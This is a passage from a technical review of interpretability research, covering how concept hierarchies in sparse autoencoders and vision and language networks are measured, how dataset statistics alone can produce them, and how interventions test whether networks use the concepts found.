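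The ordinary TopK SAE grouped related features well, and its children were usually more specific than their parents. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and active parents rarely had an active child. In ActMSAE, active parents had an active child much more often. It was also the only SAE type with many features below the second level. One of its branches placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The same branch also placed angels under birds, probably because angels have wings.

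Some of ActMSAE's depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 of its features were active together with their closest sibling in more than half of the pictures where either was active. These features were more common at the lower levels, where Grandien and colleagues found little difference in specificity between parents and children.

In every type of SAE with a graph, some parents became weaker as their children became stronger. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

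H-SAE shows that parents and children can have the right pattern of activity without forming a meaningful hierarchy of concepts. Its design ensured that they were active together, so it did well on implication and refinement, but the children often had no clear meaning. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no obvious connection to either, and the pictures that most activated one child had nothing visible in common.

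The abstractness score detected this failure, but it can mistake an incoherent feature for a broad category. It treats a feature as more specific if the pictures that activate it are more alike, so a feature that responds to unrelated pictures looks abstract even if it represents nothing. H-SAE failed because its incoherent features were the children. An incoherent parent with coherent children could pass. Grandien and colleagues checked the score on ImageNet's own hierarchy, where 94% of links passed, but all the categories there were meaningful, so the check did not test incoherent features.

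### How the analyst's choices shape the graph

The threshold has the most obvious effect. Suppose a feature for cows occurs with the feature for animals 96% of the time and with the feature for grass 82% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, cows have two parents, animals and grass. With 0.9, only animals remain, and with 0.97, cows have no parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose 0.75 by inspecting graphs and taking the lowest value that avoided false links. This is a reasonable way to get a readable graph, but the graph then looks sensible partly because of the choice of threshold.

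Grandien and colleagues link two features only if the parent is active in at least 90% of the cases where the child is active, so high implication scores on new pictures are expected. Dominance, refinement and correlation are more informative because this threshold doesn't guarantee high scores on them.

Grandien and colleagues then tidy the graph in several ways:

- They discard features that are active in fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images used to build it, because estimates for such rare features are unreliable.
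- They remove features with more than about 300 children. A feature that is active in nearly every picture would otherwise become a parent of nearly everything.
- They remove small, isolated groups whose top feature has fewer than five descendants.
- They delete shortcuts. If "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" to "beagle", they delete any direct link from "animal" to "beagle".

Deleting shortcuts hardly changed the scores. Without the other pruning, the graphs were larger but scored worse on several measures, including how often active parents had active children. The published scores are for the pruned graphs, so they describe the more orderly part of what the SAEs learned.

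The graph also depends on the rule for linking features. When Grandien and colleagues used a similarity measure instead of conditional co-activation, MP-SAE, which previously had no graph, had one with about 500 features. But its parents were active only 12% of the time when their children were, and only 3% of its children were more specific than their parents. The comparisons between SAE types stayed much the same across thresholds and linking rules, so they are more reliable than any single graph. To test an individual link, such as cows under animals, a researcher could rebuild the graph with several thresholds and both linking rules and check whether the link remains.

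## Could the dataset alone produce the measured hierarchy?

A link between two features measures how often they are active in the same images, so the content of the images can produce it. Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 images. Animals appear in 300 of them, and 100 of those show dogs. One network detects animals, and a separate network detects dogs. Each detects 90% of the images that contain its concept, their misses are independent, and neither gives false alarms.

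The dog detector is active in 90 images. The animal detector is active in 90% of those, or 81, and in 270 images altogether. So

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{animal active} \mid \text{dog active}) &= 81/90 = 0.90 \\
P(\text{dog active} \mid \text{animal active}) &= 81/270 = 0.30
\end{aligned}$$

At the threshold of 0.75 that Wittenmayer and colleagues used for their graph, "animal" becomes a parent of "dog", although the two detectors share no computation. The link is correct, but it follows entirely from the facts that dogs are animals and that each detector has learned its concept, so it isn't evidence of how any network relates the two concepts.

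The mix of images also affects the result. If the dataset had only ten animals that weren't dogs, the animal detector would be active in 99 images. The second figure would then rise to 81/99, or 0.82, and each concept would be a parent of the other.

A researcher can break an accidental link, like the earlier one between cows and grass, by adding pictures of cows indoors. No picture can break the link between dogs and animals, but the detectors' errors still provide evidence. Suppose two features in one network each respond to 90 of the 100 dogs, and 88 dogs activate both. The separate detectors overlapped on only 81, so the labels can't fully explain this result. Difficult pictures might explain it, because any two detectors may miss the same dark or blurred dogs. A researcher could check this by pairing the dog feature with an animal feature from a separately trained network. If that pair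 also overlaps on 88 dogs, the extra agreement comes from the pictures.

### A hierarchy from labels alone

The same kind of rule can build a hierarchy without any features at all. *A Web-scale system for scientific knowledge exploration* (2018) arranges research topics into levels using the tags on documents. It extends a rule that Sanderson and Croft proposed in 1999, which makes topic $x$ a parent of topic $y$ if

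$$P(x \mid y) \ge 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad P(y \mid x) < 1$$

The extended version weights each tag by its confidence, much as Wittenmayer and colleagues weight each patch by a feature's strength. In the 1,000 images, every picture labelled "dog" is also labelled "animal", while only a third of those labelled "animal" are labelled "dog". The rule therefore puts "dog" under "animal" without using a trained network.

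The links don't always combine sensibly. Suppose that in the dataset, 80 of the 100 dogs are outdoors and 16 of the 20 baskets have a dog in them. "Outdoors" becomes a parent of "dog", and "dog" a parent of "basket", even if every basket is indoors. So a three-level branch may come from two unrelated coincidences in the pictures.

### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

A dataset can also produce a hierarchy through training, in which case the network really does learn it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how this happens in deep linear networks. These have at least one layer between input and output, but their units only add up weighted inputs, without the usual fixed function. The input identifies an item, and the network learns to predict the item's properties. This table is adapted from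 their example:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Up to a constant factor, the table gives the correlations between inputs and outputs. A method called singular value decomposition splits it into patterns, each with a singular value, $s$, that measures its strength:

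| Pattern | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Let $a$ be the strength of a pattern in the network at some point in training. If the weights start out very small, Saxe and colleagues' solution amounts to

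$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The factor $a$ appears because both layers of weights have to carry the pattern, and each learns slowly while the other barely carries it. Growth is therefore slow at first, then rapid, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. The time a pattern needs to grow from a tiny value $\varepsilon$ to nearly its full strength is about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

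With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network takes about 3.0 units of time to separate animals from plants and 4.6 to separate the canary from the salmon. The learning time for a network without a middle layer doesn't include the factor $1/s$, so such a network learns both distinctions at roughly the same time (5.2 and 4.6).

The order of learning also affects the network's answers during training. When the network has learned only the first two patterns, it can't tell the two animals apart, so it gives "flies" a value of 0.5 for both. The salmon's value later falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this temporary error to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones, and prove that a network without a middle layer never makes such errors.

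### Learned by the network, predictable from the data

A network that comes to separate animals from plants, and later canaries from salmon, has learned these distinctions through training, and it wouldn't have learned them in that order without a middle layer. But anyone with the table could have predicted the order, so it is no evidence that the network has a general bias toward broad categories.

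Removing the columns "moves" and "has roots" from the table reduces the strength of the animal–plant pattern to 1, the same as the two finer patterns, and the network then learns all three at the same speed. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which middle-level categories, such as birds, have the largest singular values and are learned first. Data arranged in a ring or a grid produce patterns that aren't trees.

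What a network learns also depends on its size. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, which uses the same kind of equations, notes that a network with too few units in its middle layer learns only the strongest patterns. With two units, it would separate animals from plants but never the canary from the salmon.

The data do not completely determine the internal hierarchy either. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small starting weights, the similarities between items in the middle layer were almost identical. With large starting weights, the two networks learned the same outputs perfectly but had different internal similarities, so a tree built from one network's activity could differ from one built from the other's.

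The theory applies less directly to photographs. An ImageNet classifier has a separate label for each class, so the information that beagles and poodles are both animals has to come from the pictures. For such a classifier, the matrix of input–output correlations consists of the average picture of each class, scaled by how common the class is, and one can decompose it without training a network. But the equations above assume uncorrelated inputs and a linear network, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and real classifiers aren't linear.

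Even so, the theory plausibly explains Malashin and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-50 learned real groups of classes much sooner than random ones. Animals may simply look more like one another than like artefacts.

The dataset could also produce a hierarchy of parts and wholes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) models images and text as data in which large features are built from smaller ones, so a network that combines wheels into cars may be reproducing a structure already present in its training images.

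### Building the same hierarchy without the network

To find out what the network contributes, a researcher can apply the same method to the dataset alone:

| Source | How to build the hierarchy | What a close match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Apply the co-activation rule to the labels | The links follow from which concepts appear together |
| Captions | Link words that occur in the same captions | The links follow from how people describe the pictures |
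| Raw pixels | Group classes whose pictures differ least, pixel by pixel | The groups follow overall brightness, colour and layout |
| Simple image statistics | Group classes by measures of colour, edges or texture | The groups follow appearance that a fixed formula can detect |

Suppose a network's graph has 200 links, and a graph built from the labels of the same images contains 150 of them. The network may well have learned all 200 relations, but only the 50 links missing from the label graph need an explanation beyond the labels. The pixels or captions may account for some of these. The rest may be mistakes or relations that the labellers left out, so a person has to look at the images to tell which.

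A link that appears only in the label graph, such as "beagle" under "dog", may mean that the network lacks one of the concepts or that the SAE has absorbed the dog feature into the beagle feature.

### How much hierarchy can word counts produce?

The most detailed baseline of this kind comes from language. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". They prove that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in a regular tree, the strongest contrasts in the word vectors separate broad branches, and weaker ones separate narrower branches.

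For a tree with seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), they fitted the curve

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235 d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two words. With this curve, the main contrast between plants and animals has a strength of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for birds against fish. The broad contrast is stronger because it draws on six of the words, while the narrow one draws on two.

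Nava and Wyart then made vectors from real co-occurrence counts and tested many trees of 15 words. The main contrasts matched the theory much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words among the vectors. The vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word also matched the theory well. Word co-occurrence counts can therefore produce much of the hierarchy found in a large language model.

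Nava and Wyart also examined a pattern that Park and colleagues had found in language models, where the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal". Park and colleagues explained this by the vectors' function, since changing the kind of animal shouldn't change whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same pattern in vectors calculated from their fitted curve, and it was much weaker when they gave each concept a random parent.

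That last comparison is less independent than it seems, because the curve takes WordNet distances as input, which builds the tree into the vectors. The vectors made from real counts are a fairer baseline. Gemma did learn its hierarchy, presumably from text with similar statistics, and the result only means that no special mechanism for hierarchies is needed to explain it.

### How much do pixels explain?

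*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) compares all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. It measures how similar the pictures are with four formulas that require no training. Two compare images pixel by pixel, one compares local structure, and one, GIST, summarises the layout of the whole scene. The paper also counts how often five trained ResNet-32 networks confused each pair, and calculates how close the classes are in WordNet.

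| What was compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks' confusions and WordNet | 0.39 |
| Networks' confusions and whether the two classes are the same | 0.21 |
| Networks' confusions and the four image formulas | 0.21 |
| Image formulas and confusions combined, and WordNet | 0.23 |

The second row is a useful baseline because the comparison included each class paired with itself. Even a measure that only distinguishes identical classes from different ones will therefore agree with WordNet to some extent. When Brust and Denzler shuffled the names of the concepts in WordNet, the correlation with the combined visual measure disappeared.

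These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the networks add. A partial correlation is the correlation between two measures that remains after accounting for a third. If the combined measure's 0.23 stands in for the agreement between the image formulas and WordNet, the partial correlation between the confusions and WordNet is

$$\frac{0.39 - 0.21 \times 0.23}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.21^2)(1 - 0.23^2)}} \approx 0.36$$

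The image formulas therefore explain little of the networks' agreement with WordNet, which is evidence that simple appearance does not produce the whole hierarchy. But the formulas are crude. Shifting a picture by one pixel can greatly change a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and the five visual measures, including the confusions, had an average correlation of only 0.17 with one another. A better description of colour or texture might explain more.

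The visual measures and WordNet disagreed most on three pairs, each made up of "forest" and an animal. The animals' pictures often have a forest-like background, so the classes look alike, but WordNet places them far apart. A network that grouped these animals with forests might have learned something true about the pictures that doesn't belong in a hierarchy of categories.

### Reassigning the parents

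Shuffled controls test whether a hierarchy fits a network better than an arbitrary one would. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used two of them on the language model Pythia 12B. For each concept, they generated 400 sentences about it and collected 1,000 about other concepts. They called a unit an "expert" if its activity picked out the sentences about the concept with an average precision above 0.5. (Fedzechkina et al. (2026), in *ExpertLens*, use that name for the method.)

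They took the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and calculated the percentage that were also experts for "animal". If 200 units are experts for all four and 85 of these are also experts for "animal", the score is 42.5%. They did the same for nine other groups, then repeated the calculation with two kinds of false parent:

| Parent | Real children | Random mixture of children | Children of another parent |
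|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 42.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Occupation | 32.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Vehicle | 73.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Sport | 75.8% | 9.2% | 12.7% |

In the random mixture, "animal" might be the parent of "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red". In the last column, it might be the parent of four kinds of clothing, which is a stricter test because the children belong with each other. The real groups scored far higher in all ten cases, so chance overlap can't explain the result.

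The sentences might produce the hierarchy, however. A factual description of a dog or a horse is likely to contain the word "animal", so a unit that responds to that word could be an expert for all five concepts. A dataset-only baseline would treat each word as a unit, find the words that distinguish sentences about each of the four animals, and measure how many of those words also distinguish sentences about "animal". If that share were also about 40%, the generated text would be enough to explain the score.

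The two controls also don't test which concept is the parent and which is the child. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that pairs such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared more experts than either shared with "vehicle". The method might therefore give a high score if "dog" replaced "animal" as the parent of the other animals. Swapping a parent with one of its children would show whether the units reflect a hierarchy or only a group of related concepts.

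A shuffle of pictures can preserve a suspected shortcut, as in the earlier control for pasture. If a network groups cows, horses and sheep together, the researcher can replace them with other things that people photograph on grass, such as tents and lawnmowers. The group should survive this shuffle if it is based only on the background, but not if it is based on the animals.

### Training on a false hierarchy

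Another kind of control shuffles the hierarchy before training. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, wanted classifiers to make less serious mistakes, such as confusing two kinds of bird rather than a bird and a plant. One of their methods replaces the single correct label with probabilities that depend on the hierarchy. If $d$ is the height of the lowest category that contains both classes, divided by the height of the tree, the probability of class $A$ for a picture of class $C$ is proportional to

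$$e^{-\beta d(A, C)}$$

Suppose $\beta = 5$, the picture shows a beagle, and the only other classes are "poodle", at a distance of 0.2, and "lorry", at a distance of 1. The target becomes about 73% beagle, 27% poodle and less than 1% lorry, so the network learns that poodles are a better second guess than lorries.

They then shuffled the positions in the hierarchy and trained again, so a beagle might now have a lorry as its neighbour. On iNaturalist 2019, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, networks trained and measured with the shuffled hierarchy made much more serious mistakes than networks trained and measured with the real one. The researchers saw a similar trend on a subset of ImageNet. Training therefore has only a limited ability to impose a hierarchy that conflicts with what the pictures show.

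The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, though, so they began with features that probably grouped similar animals together. That earlier training could explain some of their resistance to the false hierarchy. Repeating the experiment with random starting weights would test this.

With several settings, the networks trained on the false hierarchy also named the exact species slightly more often than those trained on the real one. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the right relations between classes. To explain the difference, Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a hierarchy based on appearance stops a network from exploiting some fragile correlations.

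Labels can affect the measured hierarchy even if they don't mention one. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compares networks trained on everyday labels, such as "dog", with networks trained on more specific ones. Clustering the activity of a network trained on everyday labels gave clear groups for dogs, artificial items and natural items, but the network trained on specific labels had no clear hierarchy. The choice of labels may determine whether a researcher finds a hierarchy. This may not hold generally, because ImageNet classifiers trained on specific classes do show such groups.

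### Why agreement with WordNet is not enough

Many studies check a network's hierarchy against WordNet. Alsallakh and colleagues found that sorting ImageNet's classes by WordNet order revealed the same blocks of mistakes as sorting them by how the classifiers confused them. This surprised them because training had not used the hierarchy. But ImageNet's designers took its classes from WordNet, and classes that are close in WordNet often look alike or appear in similar places. A classifier can reproduce part of the tree just by confusing pictures that look alike.

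Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, conclude that vision networks encode detailed semantic hierarchies. They compared the weights leading to each class in a network's last layer and linked the most similar classes into a tree. For each link, they found the most specific WordNet category containing both classes, then averaged the depths of these categories. On 100 ImageNet classes, the average depth was about 7 to 8 for eight networks and about 8 to 9 for trees built from WordNet itself.

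Without baselines, it is hard to tell how much agreement with WordNet an average level of 7 or 8 represents. WordNet divides some areas more finely than others. "Hunting dog" is at level 15 and "motor vehicle" is at level 10, so a link between two hunting dogs raises the average more than an equally sensible link between two motor vehicles. Running the same calculation on random pairs of classes, and on trees built from raw pixels, would show how much of the average reflects learning.

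The score changes while a network trains, so the dataset alone doesn't determine it. Filus and colleagues report that it rises quickly at first and later declines, much like the correlation with WordNet that Malashin and colleagues measured. This is good evidence that training affects the hierarchy, but not that the network organises classes by meaning. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, scored at least as high as most of the networks trained with labels. Visual similarity may therefore be enough for a high score, although DINOv2 could also have learned something more abstract.

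More accurate classifiers don't necessarily agree more closely with WordNet. Bertinetto and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers had become much more accurate over several years, but the seriousness of their remaining mistakes, measured using WordNet, had hardly changed. We would expect this if the pictures largely determine which classes are easy to confuse. But the remaining mistakes involve harder pictures, so the comparison may hide some improvement.

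WordNet is an imperfect standard, so a network that disagrees with it may still have a reasonable hierarchy. Fedzechkina and colleagues made their own groups instead of using WordNet because many of its relations seem unnatural to people.

The odd links in Filus and colleagues' trees show a more serious problem. One network linked "coral reef" to "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, and another linked "robin" to "stage". The researchers looked at the training pictures that most and least supported each link. The reef and the fish often appear together, and the pictures that least supported their link were a distant view of a reef and a fish out of water. For the other link, the researchers suggest that the robin and stage pictures share a background of sky and that some musical instruments resemble branches.

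Comparison with WordNet revealed these links only because they join unrelated categories. If a network linked two species of fish because both appear in blue water, the link would match WordNet and be counted as correct.

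## Does the network use the concepts measured in it?

A network can learn a concept that has no effect on its answers. Suppose a layer has two units with activity $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a linear probe for "red" reads $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$. The network's score for one class is $4h_1 - 3h_2$. A picture that produces activity (4, 3) gives a probe reading of 4.8 and a class score of 7. Moving the activity one unit in the probe's direction, to (4.6, 3.8), raises the reading to 5.8 but leaves the class score at 7. The layer encodes redness, but this class's score doesn't depend on it. The score for a second class, $h_1 + h_2$, does depend on it and rises from 7 to 8.4.

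In an early language study, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can detect a concept even when it doesn't help the network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training set, the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one network design, they were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of unfiltered examples and 50% for guessing.

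Much of this came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The filter for tense was also imperfect, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained. A second experiment avoided both problems. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet probes detected it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes detected the "c" less accurately in them, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain information the task doesn't require.

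Showing that a network uses a concept therefore takes an intervention, either on the picture or on the network's activity.

### Changing one concept in the picture

For models that work on tables of data, there is a simple test of whether a column matters: shuffle its values among the rows and measure how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the pixels of chairs among photographs would make no sense, so Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, shuffle words instead:

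1. Write a caption for each picture that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
2. Generate a picture from each caption and measure the classifier's performance on these pictures.
3. Shuffle one concept among the captions, leave the others alone, and generate new pictures.
4. Measure the performance again. The average loss over many shuffles is the concept's importance.

Shuffling the colours among the 100 red fire engines and 100 white lorries would leave about 50 vehicles in each combination of colour and type. The colour detector's accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50%, while the shape detector's would stay at 100%. There would still be 100 red vehicles, so the overall mix of colours couldn't explain the loss.

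Jabbour and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then add them up with known weights. For 100 classifiers of coloured shapes, the method's importance scores correlated at 0.92 with the true weights. LIME and GradCAM, two methods that mark the important regions of individual pictures, reached 0.73 and 0.08. For 15 classifiers of COCO photographs, each trained to depend heavily on one object, the correlation was 0.73, and neither of the other methods exceeded 0.15. For six scene classifiers that could rely on any mixture of objects, it was only 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.66). The method is good at finding one dominant concept, but there is little evidence yet that it can rank several weaker ones.

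They also trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using training sets in which the patient's sex, age or body mass index predicted the diagnosis. Shuffling sex lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.53, shuffling age lowered it from 0.85 to 0.59, and shuffling body mass index lowered it from 0.97 to 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

These losses count as evidence only if the new pictures differ from the originals in the shuffled concept alone. To check this, Jabbour and colleagues ran a separate concept detector on the pictures before and after each shuffle. Its accuracy should fall for the shuffled concept and stay the same for the others. On the X-rays, its accuracy also changed for some signs of disease, such as lung opacity. They therefore conclude that the classifiers relied on each trait either directly or through something correlated with it.

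### Searching for a change that alters the answer

In a counterfactual method, the researcher instead starts by picking a different answer, then searches for a small change to the picture that produces it. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, list three requirements: the classifier's answer must change, the picture must stay close to the original, and it must look realistic. The third is needed because changes too small to see are often enough to alter a classifier's answer, and they don't correspond to any concept.

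*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) keeps the changes realistic by using a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. One of the paper's classifiers separates blond people from others, and few of the blond people in its training photographs are men. Searching for a version of a blond woman that the classifier would label "not blond" sometimes produced a blond man. The hair was still blond but the label had changed, so the label depended on something other than hair colour, presumably the person's sex.

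A "teacher", either a person or a trusted model, then decides whether each new picture really shows a different hair colour. The rejected pictures go into the training set with their correct labels, and the classifier trains again. The share of pictures that the teacher accepts roughly measures how much the classifier relies on the intended concept.

That share depends on the search as well as the classifier. If the generator can alter a face more easily than it can recolour hair, sex will turn up more often as the deciding change. Making a face more masculine may also shorten the hair, so testing whether sex matters by itself still requires comparing pictures that match in everything else. The method can at least suggest a shortcut that nobody had thought of, whereas DEPICT can test only the concepts in its captions. Not every counterfactual method can examine an existing network. Oueslati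 and colleagues build the classifier into the generator, so their counterfactuals explain only that classifier.

### Removing a concept from the activity

The other kind of intervention leaves the picture alone. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from a layer's activity $h$, the researcher subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

To add the concept, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$. To remove a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, the researcher subtracts $z_i d_i$. Replacing the whole activity with the SAE's reconstruction would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which could itself change the output. The later layers then run on the altered activity, and the researcher compares the output with the original one.

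In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick included removal among four tests based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts have to be. They made simple pictures in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. One class, for example, might be clean ovals in a horizontal row. They ran the pictures through five vision networks and fitted linear classifiers to predict the class from the networks' activity.

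The networks largely passed the first three tests. Their predictions followed the intended properties and were about 98% correct on ordinary test pictures. Probes for a concept such as "horizontal" worked on classes they had not been fitted to, with about 75% accuracy even when each concept's examples came from a single class. Removing one kind of concept, such as layout, mostly did not affect the probes for the other kinds.

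All five networks failed the fourth test. Removing layout should have left the class predictor unable to tell apart classes that differed only in layout, but its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the class predictor and the probes relied on different parts of the activity. For example, the network might represent "horizontal ovals" as a separate concept alongside "horizontal" and "oval". Alternatively, the single round of removal used for the main results may not have removed layout completely. Further rounds damaged the other concepts too.

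Both the probes and the class predictor were classifiers the researchers fitted to the network's final activity. The result shows that two classifiers fitted to the same activity can get the same concept from different places in it. It doesn't show whether an earlier layer uses "horizontal" to build the rest, and the evidence from earlier layers was mixed. Classes became readable only after their component concepts did, but in most of the networks the mistakes on individual pictures didn't match until the last layer.

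### What makes a feature active?

Before removing a feature, it helps to know what it responds to. Naming a feature after the patches where it is most active can mislead, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole picture and the cause may be elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in CLIP that was most active on a patch of background floor, although the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature became active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face, and the researchers named it "Despair".

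Researchers traced each feature's activity back through the network to find the image patches that contributed most to it. To test the result, they started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original image, beginning with the most important. The feature's activity recovered faster than when they inserted the patches where it had been most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active in a different place from the patches that caused the activity were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% of those in layer 22.

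This is a causal test of the link from picture to feature. Han and colleagues measured the feature's activity, not any output, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP uses "Despair". It does help in interpreting a removal experiment, because a researcher who had named this feature "floor" would draw the wrong conclusion if removing it changed an answer. A removal experiment also needs a comparison with features from a random dictionary, because those can edit a language model's answers nearly as well as trained ones.

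### Do the concepts account for the output?

Removing concepts one at a time tests each of them separately. Many methods instead explain an answer with a short list of concepts and their importances, and one can test whether the whole list reproduces what the network does. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a measure called SURF for a network's final layer. It predicts the score for class $i$ by a weighted sum:

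$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the strength of the $k$th concept in the picture and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its stated importance for the class. SURF compares these predictions with the network's scores for all classes. It also converts both into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

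Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure, SURF, and two older ones on three explanations whose quality they knew. The first was perfect because it used the final layer's own weights, the second kept the concepts but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. SURF's probability error was 0 for the first, 0.862 for the second and 0.883 for the third. One older measure gave the second explanation a perfect score because it doesn't use the importances. The other trains a small network to predict the classifier's output from the concepts. In one version, the small network agreed with the classifier's top answer for 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one, so the agreement evidently came from the small network rather than the explanation.

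They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same top answer as the network | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
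| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Five of the methods nearly always pick the same class as the network but reproduce little of the rest of its output. Kumar and Ahuja think one cause is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly.

The probability error is a harsh standard for methods whose importances were meant only as a ranking. Halving class scores of 2, 1 and 0 keeps their order but changes the probabilities enough to give an error of 0.16. But a single change of scale can't explain the low rank correlations. SURF also works only for the final layer, where the network's scores are weighted sums. A poor result doesn't mean that the network doesn't use the listed concepts, because the explanation may have left out others that matter as much.

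### Different tasks use different concepts

DINOv2 does not perform tasks such as classification by itself, so developers add a small output layer for each one. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) used an SAE to break the network's activity into 32,000 features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to three tasks. Classification used a wide range of features. For segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions, the 50 features that contributed most were all active along the edges of objects. Depth estimation relied on features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in the fineness of texture. The three sets of features overlapped only a little.

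If the output layer is linear, with weights $w$, removing feature $i$ changes the score by exactly $z_i (w \cdot d_i)$, so one can calculate the effect without running the experiment. This calculation covers only the last step and doesn't show what the feature does inside DINOv2. An output layer trained with a different random seed might also weight two similar features differently. The claim "DINOv2 uses object edges" is therefore incomplete without a specified task.

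For many classes, one of the most important features was active everywhere except on the object. It looked like a background detector, but it stopped being active when the researchers removed the object and left the background. The contributions alone did not show this dependence on the object. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and suggest that they mean roughly "the object is present, but not here".

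### Measured links between layers

The links in a co-activation graph can follow entirely from the pictures, as with the separate animal and dog detectors. A link based on the network's own calculations is better evidence. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build a graph of such links for one class at a time:

1. Divide 50 pictures of the class into regions with similar activity, separately for each layer.
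2. Group similar regions from different pictures. Each group is a concept, and its centre is the average activity of its regions.
3. Fit a concept activation vector for a concept in an earlier layer.
4. Take the regions that belong to a concept in a later layer. For each one, calculate whether a tiny step along the earlier vector would bring the later activity closer to that concept's centre.

The strength of the link is the share of regions in which the step would help. If it helps in 45 of 50 regions, the strength is 0.9. This extends TCAV from class scores to links between concepts.

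For the class "tow truck" in the network VGG16, the concepts for wheels and asphalt in layer 8 were linked to a concept for "wheel on the road" in layer 9. Across three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 roughly a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the final layer, usually the object and its background.

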